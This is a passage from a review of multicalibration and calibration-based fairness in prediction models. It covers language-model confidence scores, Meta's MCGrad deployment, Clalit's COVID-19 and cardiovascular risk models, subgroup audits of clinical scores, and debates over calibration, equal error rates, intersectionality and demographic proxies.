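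Ye and Li repeated their simulation with 90% limits. Correction brought the share of outcomes within the limit closer to 90% across groups, and it helped underrepresented groups most. Such a claim is hard to verify outside a simulation, as the loose bounds from Cherian and Candès's audit method showed.

### How confident a language model should be

The same problem arises when software attaches a confidence score to a language model's answer. Here the outcome is whether the answer is correct, and the groups are made up of prompts rather than people. A model may be right on 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8, but right on 95% of those about geography and only 60% of those about drug doses.

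In 2024 Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to scores that estimate whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. According to Ye and Li, they grouped prompts either by clustering their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, or by having a language model annotate them. Annotation can produce overlapping groups, such as prompts about medicine and prompts that ask for a number, which need multicalibration rather than a separate correction for each group.

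Detommaso and colleagues found that the 2018 algorithm overfits easily, so they stopped it early and adapted the score ranges to the data. Hansen and colleagues see this as consistent with their own experience that the standard algorithm can be hard to get working, although the underlying ideas can help large models. They also point out that the Detommaso study aimed to improve confidence scores overall and did not focus on fairness to protected groups. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is overconfident with non-native speakers, for example, would have to measure that separately, because clusters of similar prompts need not match groups of users.

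### The guarantees and their tests

The table sets each promise beside the experiments that bear on it.

| Guarantee | Test | Groups or decisions covered | Data used for scoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar false positive rates across a rich class | Kearns and colleagues, four datasets | Linear rules over 3 to 18 protected attributes | Training data | Much smaller violations; error rate up 4 points in one example, about 2 in another |
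| Right averages in every group an auditor can find | Kim and colleagues, faces, income and an invented disease | Ridge regression or small trees, without race labels | Separate test sets for PPB faces and income | Fewer mistakes for the worst-served groups, but more for men on faces |
| Correcting a rich class protects named groups | Tax and colleagues, 11 tabular datasets | Boosted trees over all features | Test data | Slightly larger average gain than methods given the list |
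| Correct averages in new populations | Kim and colleagues, US health surveys | Weights that describe the change in population | Target populations | Competitive with reweighting |
| Correct averages under complicated shifts | Ye and Li, simulation | Constant, linear and tree auditors | Simulated targets with known truth | Large gains only with trees |
| One score for several fairness constraints | *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* | Gender and race | Pennsylvania census records | Constraints approximately met, using a score not known to be multicalibrated |
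| One score for many losses | Ye and Li, simulation | Squared error only | Simulated data with known truth | Slightly worse than boosting for that loss |
| Multiclass outcomes | Futami and colleagues, patients and species | Nine and five utilities fixed in advance | Separate test sets | Substantially lower errors at branching points |
| Limits valid in every group | Ye and Li, simulation | Groups by gender and ethnicity | Simulated data | Coverage closer to 90% |
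| Calibrated confidence in language models | Detommaso and colleagues | Clusters and annotations of prompts | Answers to prompts | Useful for overall confidence; protected groups not the focus |

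## Deployed systems and case reports

The experiments described so far mostly used public datasets, and nobody made decisions with the resulting scores. A few organizations have put multicalibration, or a simpler related method, into systems that make live predictions. Their reports can show whether the methods run at scale and whether engineers and doctors will accept them. But the people who wrote these reports usually also built the systems, and they chose what to measure.

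### What kept engineers away

The largest known deployment is at Meta. Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad, the company's boosted-tree method, runs on hundreds of production models and makes more than a million corrected predictions a second. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Meta. Tax and colleagues also describe three obstacles that had kept multicalibration out of industry.

Most multicalibration methods need a list of groups, each with a yes-or-no definition such as "an adult in the US". Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to draw up such a list and had no guidelines to follow. The list must also be updated as laws and company policies change. Some teams have no particular group in mind and only want better predictions. MCGrad avoids the problem by requiring only a list of features.

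Speed is another obstacle. Tax and colleagues timed three methods on census data with about a million training records. With 1,000 groups, the 2018 algorithm took about 5,000 microseconds per prediction and the tree ensemble of Jin and colleagues took about 1,300. MCGrad took about 20 regardless of the number of groups. A system making a million predictions a second, each on one processor core, would need roughly 5,000, 1,300 and 20 cores respectively.

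Engineers also worried about making a working model worse. They cared about calibration across groups, but not enough to accept a higher log loss. MCGrad's early stopping is meant to address this worry by leaving the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help on validation data. Engineers distrusted methods that need tuning, because settings that work today might fail when the model is retrained. Tax and colleagues therefore searched for default settings on 35 of Meta's internal datasets. Among the settings that never worsened the log loss or the ranking of cases, they chose the ones with the lowest average multicalibration error.

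Dropping the list of groups saves engineers work, but it is a drawback for fairness because a team that never names a group has no particular reason to check how that group fares.

### Results on Meta's production models

Tax and colleagues ran the live tests on Looper, a Meta platform that trains models, compares each new version with the current one on live traffic, and promotes the new version if it does significantly better. They tested 27 models, all boosted trees with Platt scaling. Replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad gave a significant improvement in 24 of the 27 tests, more than chance can explain, and those 24 versions went into production.

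The area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which is higher when a model ranks cases above non-cases, also rose for 24 of the models and didn't change noticeably for the other three. Exact figures are available for only the four most recent models, because Meta deletes older data. Their PRAUC rose by 1.4%, 6.4%, 23.9% and 33.4%. For the model with the largest gain, the average squared error fell by less than half a percent.

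PRAUC measures ranking, not calibration. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so any gain in PRAUC over it must come from new predictive information that MCGrad's trees extract from the features. The public benchmarks didn't show whether MCGrad would help a model that already used boosted trees. These tests suggest that it does, but they don't show whether training the original trees for longer would have helped as much.

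The other results come from a second internal platform, where Tax and colleagues evaluated production models with and without MCGrad on test data. They collected these results in two periods.

| | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with higher PRAUC | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86.0% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
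| Median change in PRAUC | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| PRAUC, worst tenth of models | down 2.1% or more | down 4.9% or more |
| ECE, worst tenth of models | up 7.6% or more | up 26% or more |

For a typical model, MCGrad more than halved the ECE and barely changed the ranking. But these models had not previously been corrected, so Platt scaling might have achieved much of the same reduction. The live tests compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, but the paper reports no ECE for them. Neither set of results directly shows that MCGrad calibrates Meta's models better than Platt scaling would.

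Early stopping protects a model only if the validation data resemble the data the model is later used on. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes by the engineers. In some cases the training and test data clearly came from different populations, and in others the engineers had weighted the training records but not the test records. They acknowledge that MCGrad could make predictions worse if the relation between features and outcomes changes later.

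None of Meta's production results are broken down by group, protected or otherwise, and the group-level errors in the paper all come from public datasets. The reports from Meta therefore show that the method is practical and improves overall measures, but not whether it made predictions fairer for any of Meta's users. They also omit what the models predict and what happened to the people scored.

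Tax and colleagues argue that their findings contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. Meta's production data give some support to Tax and colleagues on accuracy, since most of the models improved on both calibration and ranking. The data can't show whether isotonic regression is competitive, because the live tests used Platt scaling instead, and because Hansen and colleagues judged methods by the worst group's calibration, which Meta's production figures don't include.

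### A COVID-19 model built from published death rates

In early 2020, Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population, wanted to know which of its members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19, but it had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from Clalit and several universities built a mortality model without such records. The team included Guy Rothblum, a co-inventor of multicalibration.

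The team first trained boosted trees on the records of 1.05 million members over age 10 to predict a related outcome, hospitalization for a severe respiratory infection or sepsis, which 1.1% of them had within a year. This model could rank people by vulnerability, but its probabilities were for the wrong disease. The team then took COVID-19 death rates by age and by sex from a Chinese report and adjusted them for differences between the two countries' populations. Finally, it shifted the scores of each age group and each sex group until every group's average was within 1% of its target, presumably meaning one percentage point. This took several passes because the age groups overlap with the sex groups.

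Barda and colleagues call this step multicalibration, but it is multiaccuracy, because they had only published averages and so could match only each group's average. They had also planned to use death rates for people with particular illnesses, but dropped the idea because of doubts about the quality of the Chinese data.

Clalit started using the model in mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Care providers phoned members with a predicted risk of at least 10%, who made up 4.3% of members over age 10. These members and the 6.7% with a risk between 5% and 10% also received text messages about distancing and remote care. Clalit also used the scores to help decide whom to test first and where to treat confirmed patients. Doctors reconsidered admission for patients they thought could stay out of hospital if the predicted risk was 10% or more. Patients in the 5% to 10% range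 could stay out of hospital, with more frequent daily follow-up.

The team could check the model only later, on 4,179 patients diagnosed by mid-April, 143 of whom died. In about 94% of possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score. The table compares two score cutoffs with the high-risk criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which include everyone aged 65 or older and people with certain conditions.

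| Rule | Patients marked high-risk | Share of deaths included | Death rate among those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 10% or more | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| Predicted risk of 5% or more | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% | 8% |

With the 5% cutoff, Clalit would have marked about 630 of these patients, including 126 of the 143 who died. The CDC criteria would have included about 14 more of the deaths but marked about 1,000 more people, which matters for a service with limited staff to make phone calls.

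Evidence on calibration is thinner. Barda and colleagues show it only in a plot for all patients together. The uncorrected scores were much too low, and the corrected ones were much closer to the observed death rates. But the uncorrected scores were for a different disease, so they would be expected to be inaccurate, and multiplying them all by one constant might have fixed part of the error. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, giving everyone the published death rate for their age.

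The tolerance of one percentage point was loose for younger patients. Of the 3,091 patients under 60 in the validation group, five died (about 0.2%), so a group's average score could be several times too high and still pass. An error of this size hardly affects decisions made at cutoffs of 5% and 10%, but it would matter to a 35-year-old who wanted to know their own risk.

A model already in use is also hard to check because acting on its predictions can change the outcomes. If the calls and closer follow-up prevented deaths among people with high scores, those scores would look too high. If the scores looked right, the interventions might have done little, or the original predictions might have been too low. Barda and colleagues didn't compare members who received calls with similar members who didn't, so the effect on deaths is unknown. They warn that, without patient records for testing,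 a poor model could enter clinical use at a critical time. Clalit's clinicians reviewed the predictions by hand before deployment to reduce that risk.

### Correcting scores that doctors already use

*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test by Clalit's researchers on two widely known risk scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which predict cardiovascular disease, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures. The researchers had records of 1,021,041 patients for the PCE and 1,116,324 for FRAX. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

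The PCE and FRAX scores were both well calibrated overall, but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the groups. The main measure was calibration-in-the-large, which compares a group's average predicted risk with its observed rate. Correcting the scores with an adapted version of the 2018 algorithm reduced the variance of this measure across the groups by 98.8% for PCE and 94.3% for FRAX. These figures make the change look larger than it is because variance is a squared quantity. The standard deviation fell to about a ninth of its original size for PCE and about a quarter for FRAX, which is still a big improvement.

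*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, adds that the team used 70% of the patients for the correction and tested the results on the other 30%, and that each group had to have at least 5,000 members, about 0.5% of the patients. The theorems guarantee little for a group that small, but with a million records researchers can measure its calibration directly. The team did not measure calibration for smaller groups.

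The large gains are compatible with the small ones that Hansen and colleagues found in tabular data, because the Hansen models were tested on the same population they were trained on, whereas PCE and FRAX were developed elsewhere. Barda and colleagues point out that scores often fit poorly for groups that were rare in the data used to develop them. Like Clalit, a hospital that buys a score is usually applying a model developed on other patients.

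The study was retrospective, so it shows how the corrected scores would have matched past outcomes, but not how doctors would have used them. All the patients also came from Clalit. Theorists had suggested that this kind of correction would hold up when the patients or the data change. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested this for fairness in medical models, and they trained models to do so.

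La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair Admission Risk Prediction with Proportional Multicalibration*, dealt with the problem that a fixed tolerance means little for low-risk groups. An error of one percentage point is a twentieth of the risk in a group with a 20% rate, but half of it in a group with a 2% rate. Doctors might learn to distrust the scores for the second group. Proportional multicalibration therefore divides the error for each combination of group and score range by the observed rate there:

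|observed rate − average prediction| / observed rate ≤ α.

They tested a correction method for this standard, again on past records, using emergency department visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The method improved several measures of calibration across intersecting groups with almost no loss in classification performance. The standard is hard to meet when outcomes are rare, because a small absolute error is then a large relative error, and detecting it takes many patients.

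A deployed model may need a much simpler correction than multicalibration. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) examined a model in use at a large New York health system. Logistic recalibration, which adjusts all scores with a single curve regardless of group, improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups. The study didn't compare recalibration with retraining the model.

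### Auditing a score from the outside

Hospitals and regulators often have to judge a score without access to the model behind it. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that needs only patients' features, their outcomes and the model's predictions. They audited two deployed scores, neither of which they had built. The team came from two US universities, Google and a smaller company, and had funding from Rocket Companies and a University of Michigan institute.

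The audit looks for errors in "pockets", which are sets of patients who are alike in the features that predict the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Set aside separate data for finding pockets and for testing them, keeping all the patients of any one hospital together.
2. On the first part, train a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict the outcome. Treat two patients as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch.
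3. Link each patient to the most similar others, and divide the resulting network into clusters. These are the pockets.
4. Make a second set of pockets with a simpler method, which weights each feature by its coefficient in a linear model of the outcome.
5. Fix the rules that assign patients to pockets, then apply them to the test data. In each pocket, compare the average prediction with the outcome rate, and compare the average errors of two groups, such as Black and White patients.

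The confidence intervals hold for all tested pockets at once and allow for similarities among patients of the same hospital. The audit reports a pocket as untested if it has too few patients or expected outcomes. Because the pockets don't depend on any model's errors, an auditor can use the same ones to compare several models.

This check is weaker than multicalibration because it covers only a few subgroups and uses only averages, so errors can still cancel out within a subgroup. But it can separate two causes of a gap between groups that a simple comparison would mix together. A model may be wrong about very sick patients of every race, and one race may have more of them, or it may treat equally sick patients differently depending on race.

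Modenesi and colleagues tested the audit on simulated predictions with planted errors. They scored each method by how many of the affected people it flagged and how many of the people it flagged were affected. When the error affected one demographic group, the audit beat the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios, lost in one, and was statistically indistinguishable from it in the other. When the error affected everyone in some region of the data, the audit beat every available alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios with small errors, but only 8 of 15 with larger ones.

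When the errors were small, the audit did worse in all three remaining scenarios than a method that learns its groups from the model's own errors. These losses follow from the audit's design. In two of the scenarios, the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. For example, a software fault might affect patients registered on a particular day, and separating those patients from others would not help a forest trained to predict illness. Multicalibration algorithms search the model's errors, so they should be better at finding such faults.

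In most simulations with no error to find, the false alarm rate was near or below the 5% target. The exception was a test for local errors with 150 clusters of related patients, such as patients from the same hospital, where the rate was 9.1%. The team compared its pockets only with other ways of forming groups inside the same audit, so the results don't show that its method beats published tools for finding model failures.

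### What the audit found in two health care scores

One application used synthetic data based on a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted costs instead of health, and Obermeyer and colleagues had earlier found that it understated how ill Black patients were. Modenesi and colleagues converted its score into a predicted number of chronic conditions for 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them from Black patients.

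The overall averages were close, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But in a subgroup of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of the total, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier subgroups, it was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72. The second set of subgroups isolated a more extreme group, the 3% of patient-years with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, for which the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the patients had 7.7.

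The score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients', partly because 49% of Black patient-years were in the high blood pressure subgroup, compared with 33% of White patient-years. But a gap of 0.61 remained within that subgroup. Calculating roughly from these figures, the larger share of Black patients in the subgroup accounts for about 0.2 of the total gap, and differences between patients in the same subgroup account for most of the rest. Adding places for very sick patients would therefore help Black patients but wouldn't remove the gap.

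Modenesi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the number of conditions directly. The audit found no errors or racial gaps in any of its subgroups, although a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained. The data are synthetic, so the exact figures may not hold for the original patients.

The second application used real records. APACHE IVa estimates the chance that an intensive care patient will die in hospital, and hospitals use scores like it to judge whether their death rates are higher than expected. The audit covered 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals. Over all of them, APACHE IVa predicted a death rate of 11.0%, and 8.1% of patients died. The pockets show where the excess came from:

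| Pocket | Predicted death rate | Observed death rate | Error in percentage points, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | +4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
| Low risk, half of all stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Neurological patients | Not tested | Not tested | One hospital had over 20% of the stays |

The low-risk and moderate-risk pockets have almost the same average prediction, but patients in the moderate-risk pocket died more than twice as often. Recalibration based only on the score would have trouble correcting the predictions for one pocket without making them worse for the other. The difference could also distort comparisons between hospitals. A unit with patients like those in the low-risk pocket would have fewer than half its expected deaths, while one with patients like those in the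 moderate-risk pocket would look average, even if both provided equally good care.

Modenesi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they added it after looking at the test data. They repeated it at the stricter threshold that their simulations suggest for patients clustered in hospitals. The error in the low-risk pocket was still significant, but the error for ventilated patients was not. A new model, trained on patients from other hospitals in the same dataset, had no detectable error in any of the three testable pockets.

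The audit provided much less information about race. Earlier research had found that intensive care scores overestimate deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. The audit had enough data to compare Black and White patients in only two broad pockets, and it detected no gap in either. Hispanic patients were so concentrated in a few hospitals that the audit couldn't test them at all. A shorter audit of two chest X-ray models found that both underestimated the chance of fluid around the lungs by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket with 3% of the images. It also lacked the data to test for a local difference between the sexes for 53% of the women's images.

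## Arguments over whether calibration in every group is fairness

An audit with enough data on every group would still not settle whether a score is fair. A hospital and its critics can agree on the calibration figures and still disagree about what the score should predict, which errors matter, which groups count, and whether anyone should use data on race or sex to check the score.

### Calibrated to the wrong outcome

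The care-management score from the previous section is the best-known case. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the score with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile of the score for a programme of extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

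| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for both races as a prediction of cost, but it understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

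Both can be true because, among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, even a perfect prediction of cost would on average give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. Multicalibrating the score to cost could remove the remaining 3% or 4% gap in costs, but most of the gap in illness would stay.

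Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to prevent discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data. They name "unfair" data as the most important problem their method does not address.

In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, the Black share of automatically marked patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the most quoted figure for how much a better target would have helped, and *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation instead swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swap used each patient's actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm would know in advance.

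They also trained new models on different targets, which gives a more realistic estimate:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

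Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. Each model was best at predicting the target it was trained on, so none is the most accurate for every target. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) makes the general point that accuracy is always relative to a chosen output variable. The theorem that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy likewise concerns accuracy in predicting the recorded outcome.

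A defender of multicalibration can reply that this is an argument for choosing the outcome carefully, and that the method works with any outcome a hospital chooses. The care-management case shows that a manufacturer can fix a bad choice. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, without any change to the training method.

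But a better outcome may also be biased. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed conditions can make them look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also checking blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a way to compare candidate outcomes using little data, and tests it on 1,024 patients from the same care-management case. A hospital can use such a comparison to spot a biased outcome, but someone still has to decide whether the programme exists to help the sick or to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who made that choice and which alternatives they considered.

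### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Even if everyone accepts the outcome being predicted, calibrated scores will usually produce different error rates in groups with different base rates, as the impossibility results show. The founders defend this with the accurate two-city rain forecast described earlier. They imagine the mayor of the rainier city, A, complaining that the forecast hurt tourism, because A's sunny days were as sunny as city B's but got a much gloomier forecast. They answer that nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones a year ahead. Computing an error rate means grouping days, or people, by outcomes that the forecaster did not yet know.

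The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar argument with coins, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a reply to him. Each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and the algorithm predicts heads or tails from that chance. No prediction could be better or fairer to anyone, yet if the people are split between two rooms, the error rates in the rooms can differ. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require most statistical criteria, including equal error rates.

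The case for equal error rates is easier to see when the errors do serious harm. Suppose a court detains every defendant with a score of 0.60 and releases everyone with a score of 0.20, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both of two groups of 1,000:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a score of 0.60 | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants with a score of 0.20 | 500 | 800 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
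| Released, would not have reoffended | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

Prediction is imperfect for everyone, but a member of group A who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to be locked up as such a person in group B. If poverty or past discrimination explains group A's higher reoffending rate, it also harms these people by making them more likely to be locked up. As noted earlier, the founders accept that past discrimination can justify enforcing equal error rates.

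But equalizing the rates also harms people. The court could lower group A's rate to 11% by releasing 333 of its members with a score of 0.60, while detaining everyone in group B with the same score. About 200 of the people released would reoffend, perhaps against their own neighbours. Alternatively, the court could raise group B's rate to 33% by detaining 200 of its members with a score of 0.20, which would help nobody in group A. In a summary of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly.

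In medicine, equalizing error rates can harm the group at higher risk. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give the example of breast cancer screening. Older women have the disease more often, so lowering their false positive rate to match that of younger women could mean missing more of their cancers.

Error rates also depend on where someone draws the line between high and low risk. The COMPAS tool gives scores from 1 to 10. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that the news organization ProPublica got its widely quoted error rates by calling scores of 1 to 4 low risk and 5 to 10 high risk. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) adds that ProPublica gave no clear argument for why unequal error rates amount to discrimination.

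None of this shows that fairness requires calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* concludes that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we do not think a lack of calibration makes an ordinary hiring decision unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

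The reply to Hedden summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that equal error rates are not necessary for every system, but holds that his argument does not apply to most systems now in use. People differ from coins in an important way, because a coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's score reflects how other people with the same recorded features behaved. Calibration does not address a person's objection to being judged by what others did.

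For some decisions, the order of the scores matters more than their values. A transplant service with ten organs, for example, needs to know which patients are in most danger. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) therefore favors a measure that compares, across groups, how well a model ranks patients by how soon an event happens to them. It argues that a guarantee of calibration is less robust than getting this order right, but acknowledges that its measure does not ensure calibration.

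Requiring equal error rates across a rich class of groups sharpens the conflict. The paper that introduced multicalibration describes a university where the strongest students in one group apply to engineering, while those in the general population apply to business. A predictor of success could have equal error rates for the two groups overall. Forcing the rates to match among business applicants and among engineering applicants would then be unfair to qualified people in both groups, because the two groups' applicants to each subject really do differ.

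*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, described earlier, offers one way to reduce the conflict. It gets the probabilities right first and then adjusts only the cutoffs, which requires no further labelled data. The moral disagreement remains, but people can see the choice in the cutoffs and argue about the reasons for it. For example, the court might release defendants in group A who score 0.60 but detain those in group B with the same score.

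### Discrimination by leaving things out

A score can be calibrated for every race and still be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a lender that predicts default from an applicant's zip code alone. Within each zip code, Black and White applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live where default rates are higher. The score is calibrated for both races, yet using it closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

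Suppose 1,000 people apply from one such neighbourhood. 600 of them have a steady income and a 10% chance of default, and the other 400 have no steady income and a 35% chance. The neighbourhood's overall default rate is 20%. A lender that looks only at zip codes and approves applicants with a risk below 15% will reject all 1,000, including the 600 it would have approved if it had looked at their incomes.

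If the lender instead approved everyone with a score below 25%, the same crude score would get all 1,000 applicants a loan. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concludes that making a group's scores less precise can raise or lower the number of approvals, depending on which side of the cutoff the group's average falls. Broad risk categories can also hide discrimination. A lender could use a stricter standard for one race when sorting applicants into "low risk" and "high risk", and the categories could still look calibrated.

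If the class of groups is rich enough to include "people in this neighbourhood with a steady income", the predictor fails the test, because a score of 0.20 is 10 percentage points too high for them. A multicalibrated predictor would give scores of about 0.10 and 0.35, and the lender would approve the 600. So multicalibration answers the redlining objection when the lender has recorded incomes and the group is large enough. If the lender has 100,000 applicants, the error for these 600 contributes only 0.0006 to the size-weighted measure, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow it.

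Multicalibration gives no protection if a lender never asks about income, so a lender that wants to discriminate can do so by keeping poor records. An outside auditor with access to tax or credit data could still find the problem, but only if the auditor, not the lender, decides which features to use.

Sometimes the feature missing from a risk score is race. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a health risk score that relied partly on family history, which was underreported more for some races than for others. A version that ignored race underestimated risk for Black participants, and a version that used race was better calibrated. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk when the score ignored race, and 74.4% when it used race. Leaving race out would have given Black participants less access to any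 screening that depended on the score.

### Who chooses the groups

The theory's rich classes of groups are attractive because nobody has to guess in advance who will be wronged. But practitioners often start from a short list of legally protected or historically disadvantaged groups, much as Hansen and colleagues did.

The moral argument for the short list is that race, sex and disability matter because people have used them to exclude others. In the census test described earlier, the worst-calibrated group was defined partly by whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about telephones. An error in such a group is a flaw in the model, but it is hard to call an injustice. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in a textbook on fair machine learning, treats which groups should concern us as a normative question. We can't answer it by setting a bound on computing power, because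 a group that is hard to describe may deserve as much concern as one that is easy to describe.

But a short list of groups weakens one of the main arguments for calibration, which is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. Everybody belongs to many groups, and a score has the same meaning in all of them only if it is calibrated in all of them. In the first section's example, all the patients had a score of 0.30, while the actual rate was 40% in group A, 20% in group B and 30% among the 50 patients in both. If the hospital had checked only group A, it would have judged the score 10 points too low for those 50, and if it had checked only group B, 10 points too high. Only perfect prediction is calibrated across every conceivable group. Multicalibration keeps the score's meaning the same only across the groups in the class.

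Checking combinations of traits may look like a direct answer to concerns about intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989, drawing on lawsuits by Black women. In one of them, the women sued General Motors, which had hired White women and Black men. The court would not let them combine claims of race and sex discrimination, which hid the treatment of Black women in particular. This is the same pattern as fairness gerrymandering, and a method that checks Black women as a group can detect it.

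Crenshaw's idea, however, was about more than combinations of attributes. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong criticizes researchers who define intersectional fairness as equal statistics across subgroups. Kong argues that they study how attributes such as race and gender overlap, when the central concern is how racism and sexism work together. Kong also argues that they must either keep splitting groups into smaller ones or stop at an arbitrary point.

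Kong's objections were to equal rates of outcomes, but both also apply to multicalibration. Multicalibration can answer the dilemma because it covers as many groups as the data and computing power allow. The stopping point is therefore not arbitrary, though the reason for it is practical rather than moral. Multicalibration has no comparable answer to the first objection. Suppose a hospital multicalibrated the care-management score to cost for Black women, older Black women and every further combination. The hospital would then accurately predict how little the health system spends on each group, but multicalibration would not explain why spending is so low or change it.

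Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that whether an algorithm can be fair is the wrong question, because its statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. In this view, researchers should study the organization that uses the algorithm and the politics around it.

The care-management case gives this view mixed support. For most patients, enrolment in the programme depended on doctors and administrative rules as well as the score, and only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health. Human judgment corrected very little of the problem in this case, so the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal.

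### When nobody has recorded race or sex

Many organizations that want to check or correct a score do not have the demographic data to do so. Companies often choose not to ask customers about their race, and privacy rules can keep hospitals from sharing that information. A common workaround is to estimate it, and one widely used method does so from a person's surname and where they live.

Assigning each person their most likely race can give the wrong error rate for a group, even if most of the assignments are correct. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 300 of them Black, and its model makes 100 mistakes, 45 of them on Black applicants. The error rate for Black applicants is 45/300, or 15%. If the best available estimate gives each of the 100 misclassified applicants a 45% chance of being Black, this method would label all 100 as not Black, and the estimated error rate for Black applicants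 would be zero.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, keep the guesses as probabilities and require them to be right on average where it matters. Someone who has data on race trains the proxy, and others use it later to train fair models without ever seeing that data. Write z for membership in the group (1 or 0), ẑ for the proxy's guess, and h for a model that predicts the outcome y. The proxy must satisfy

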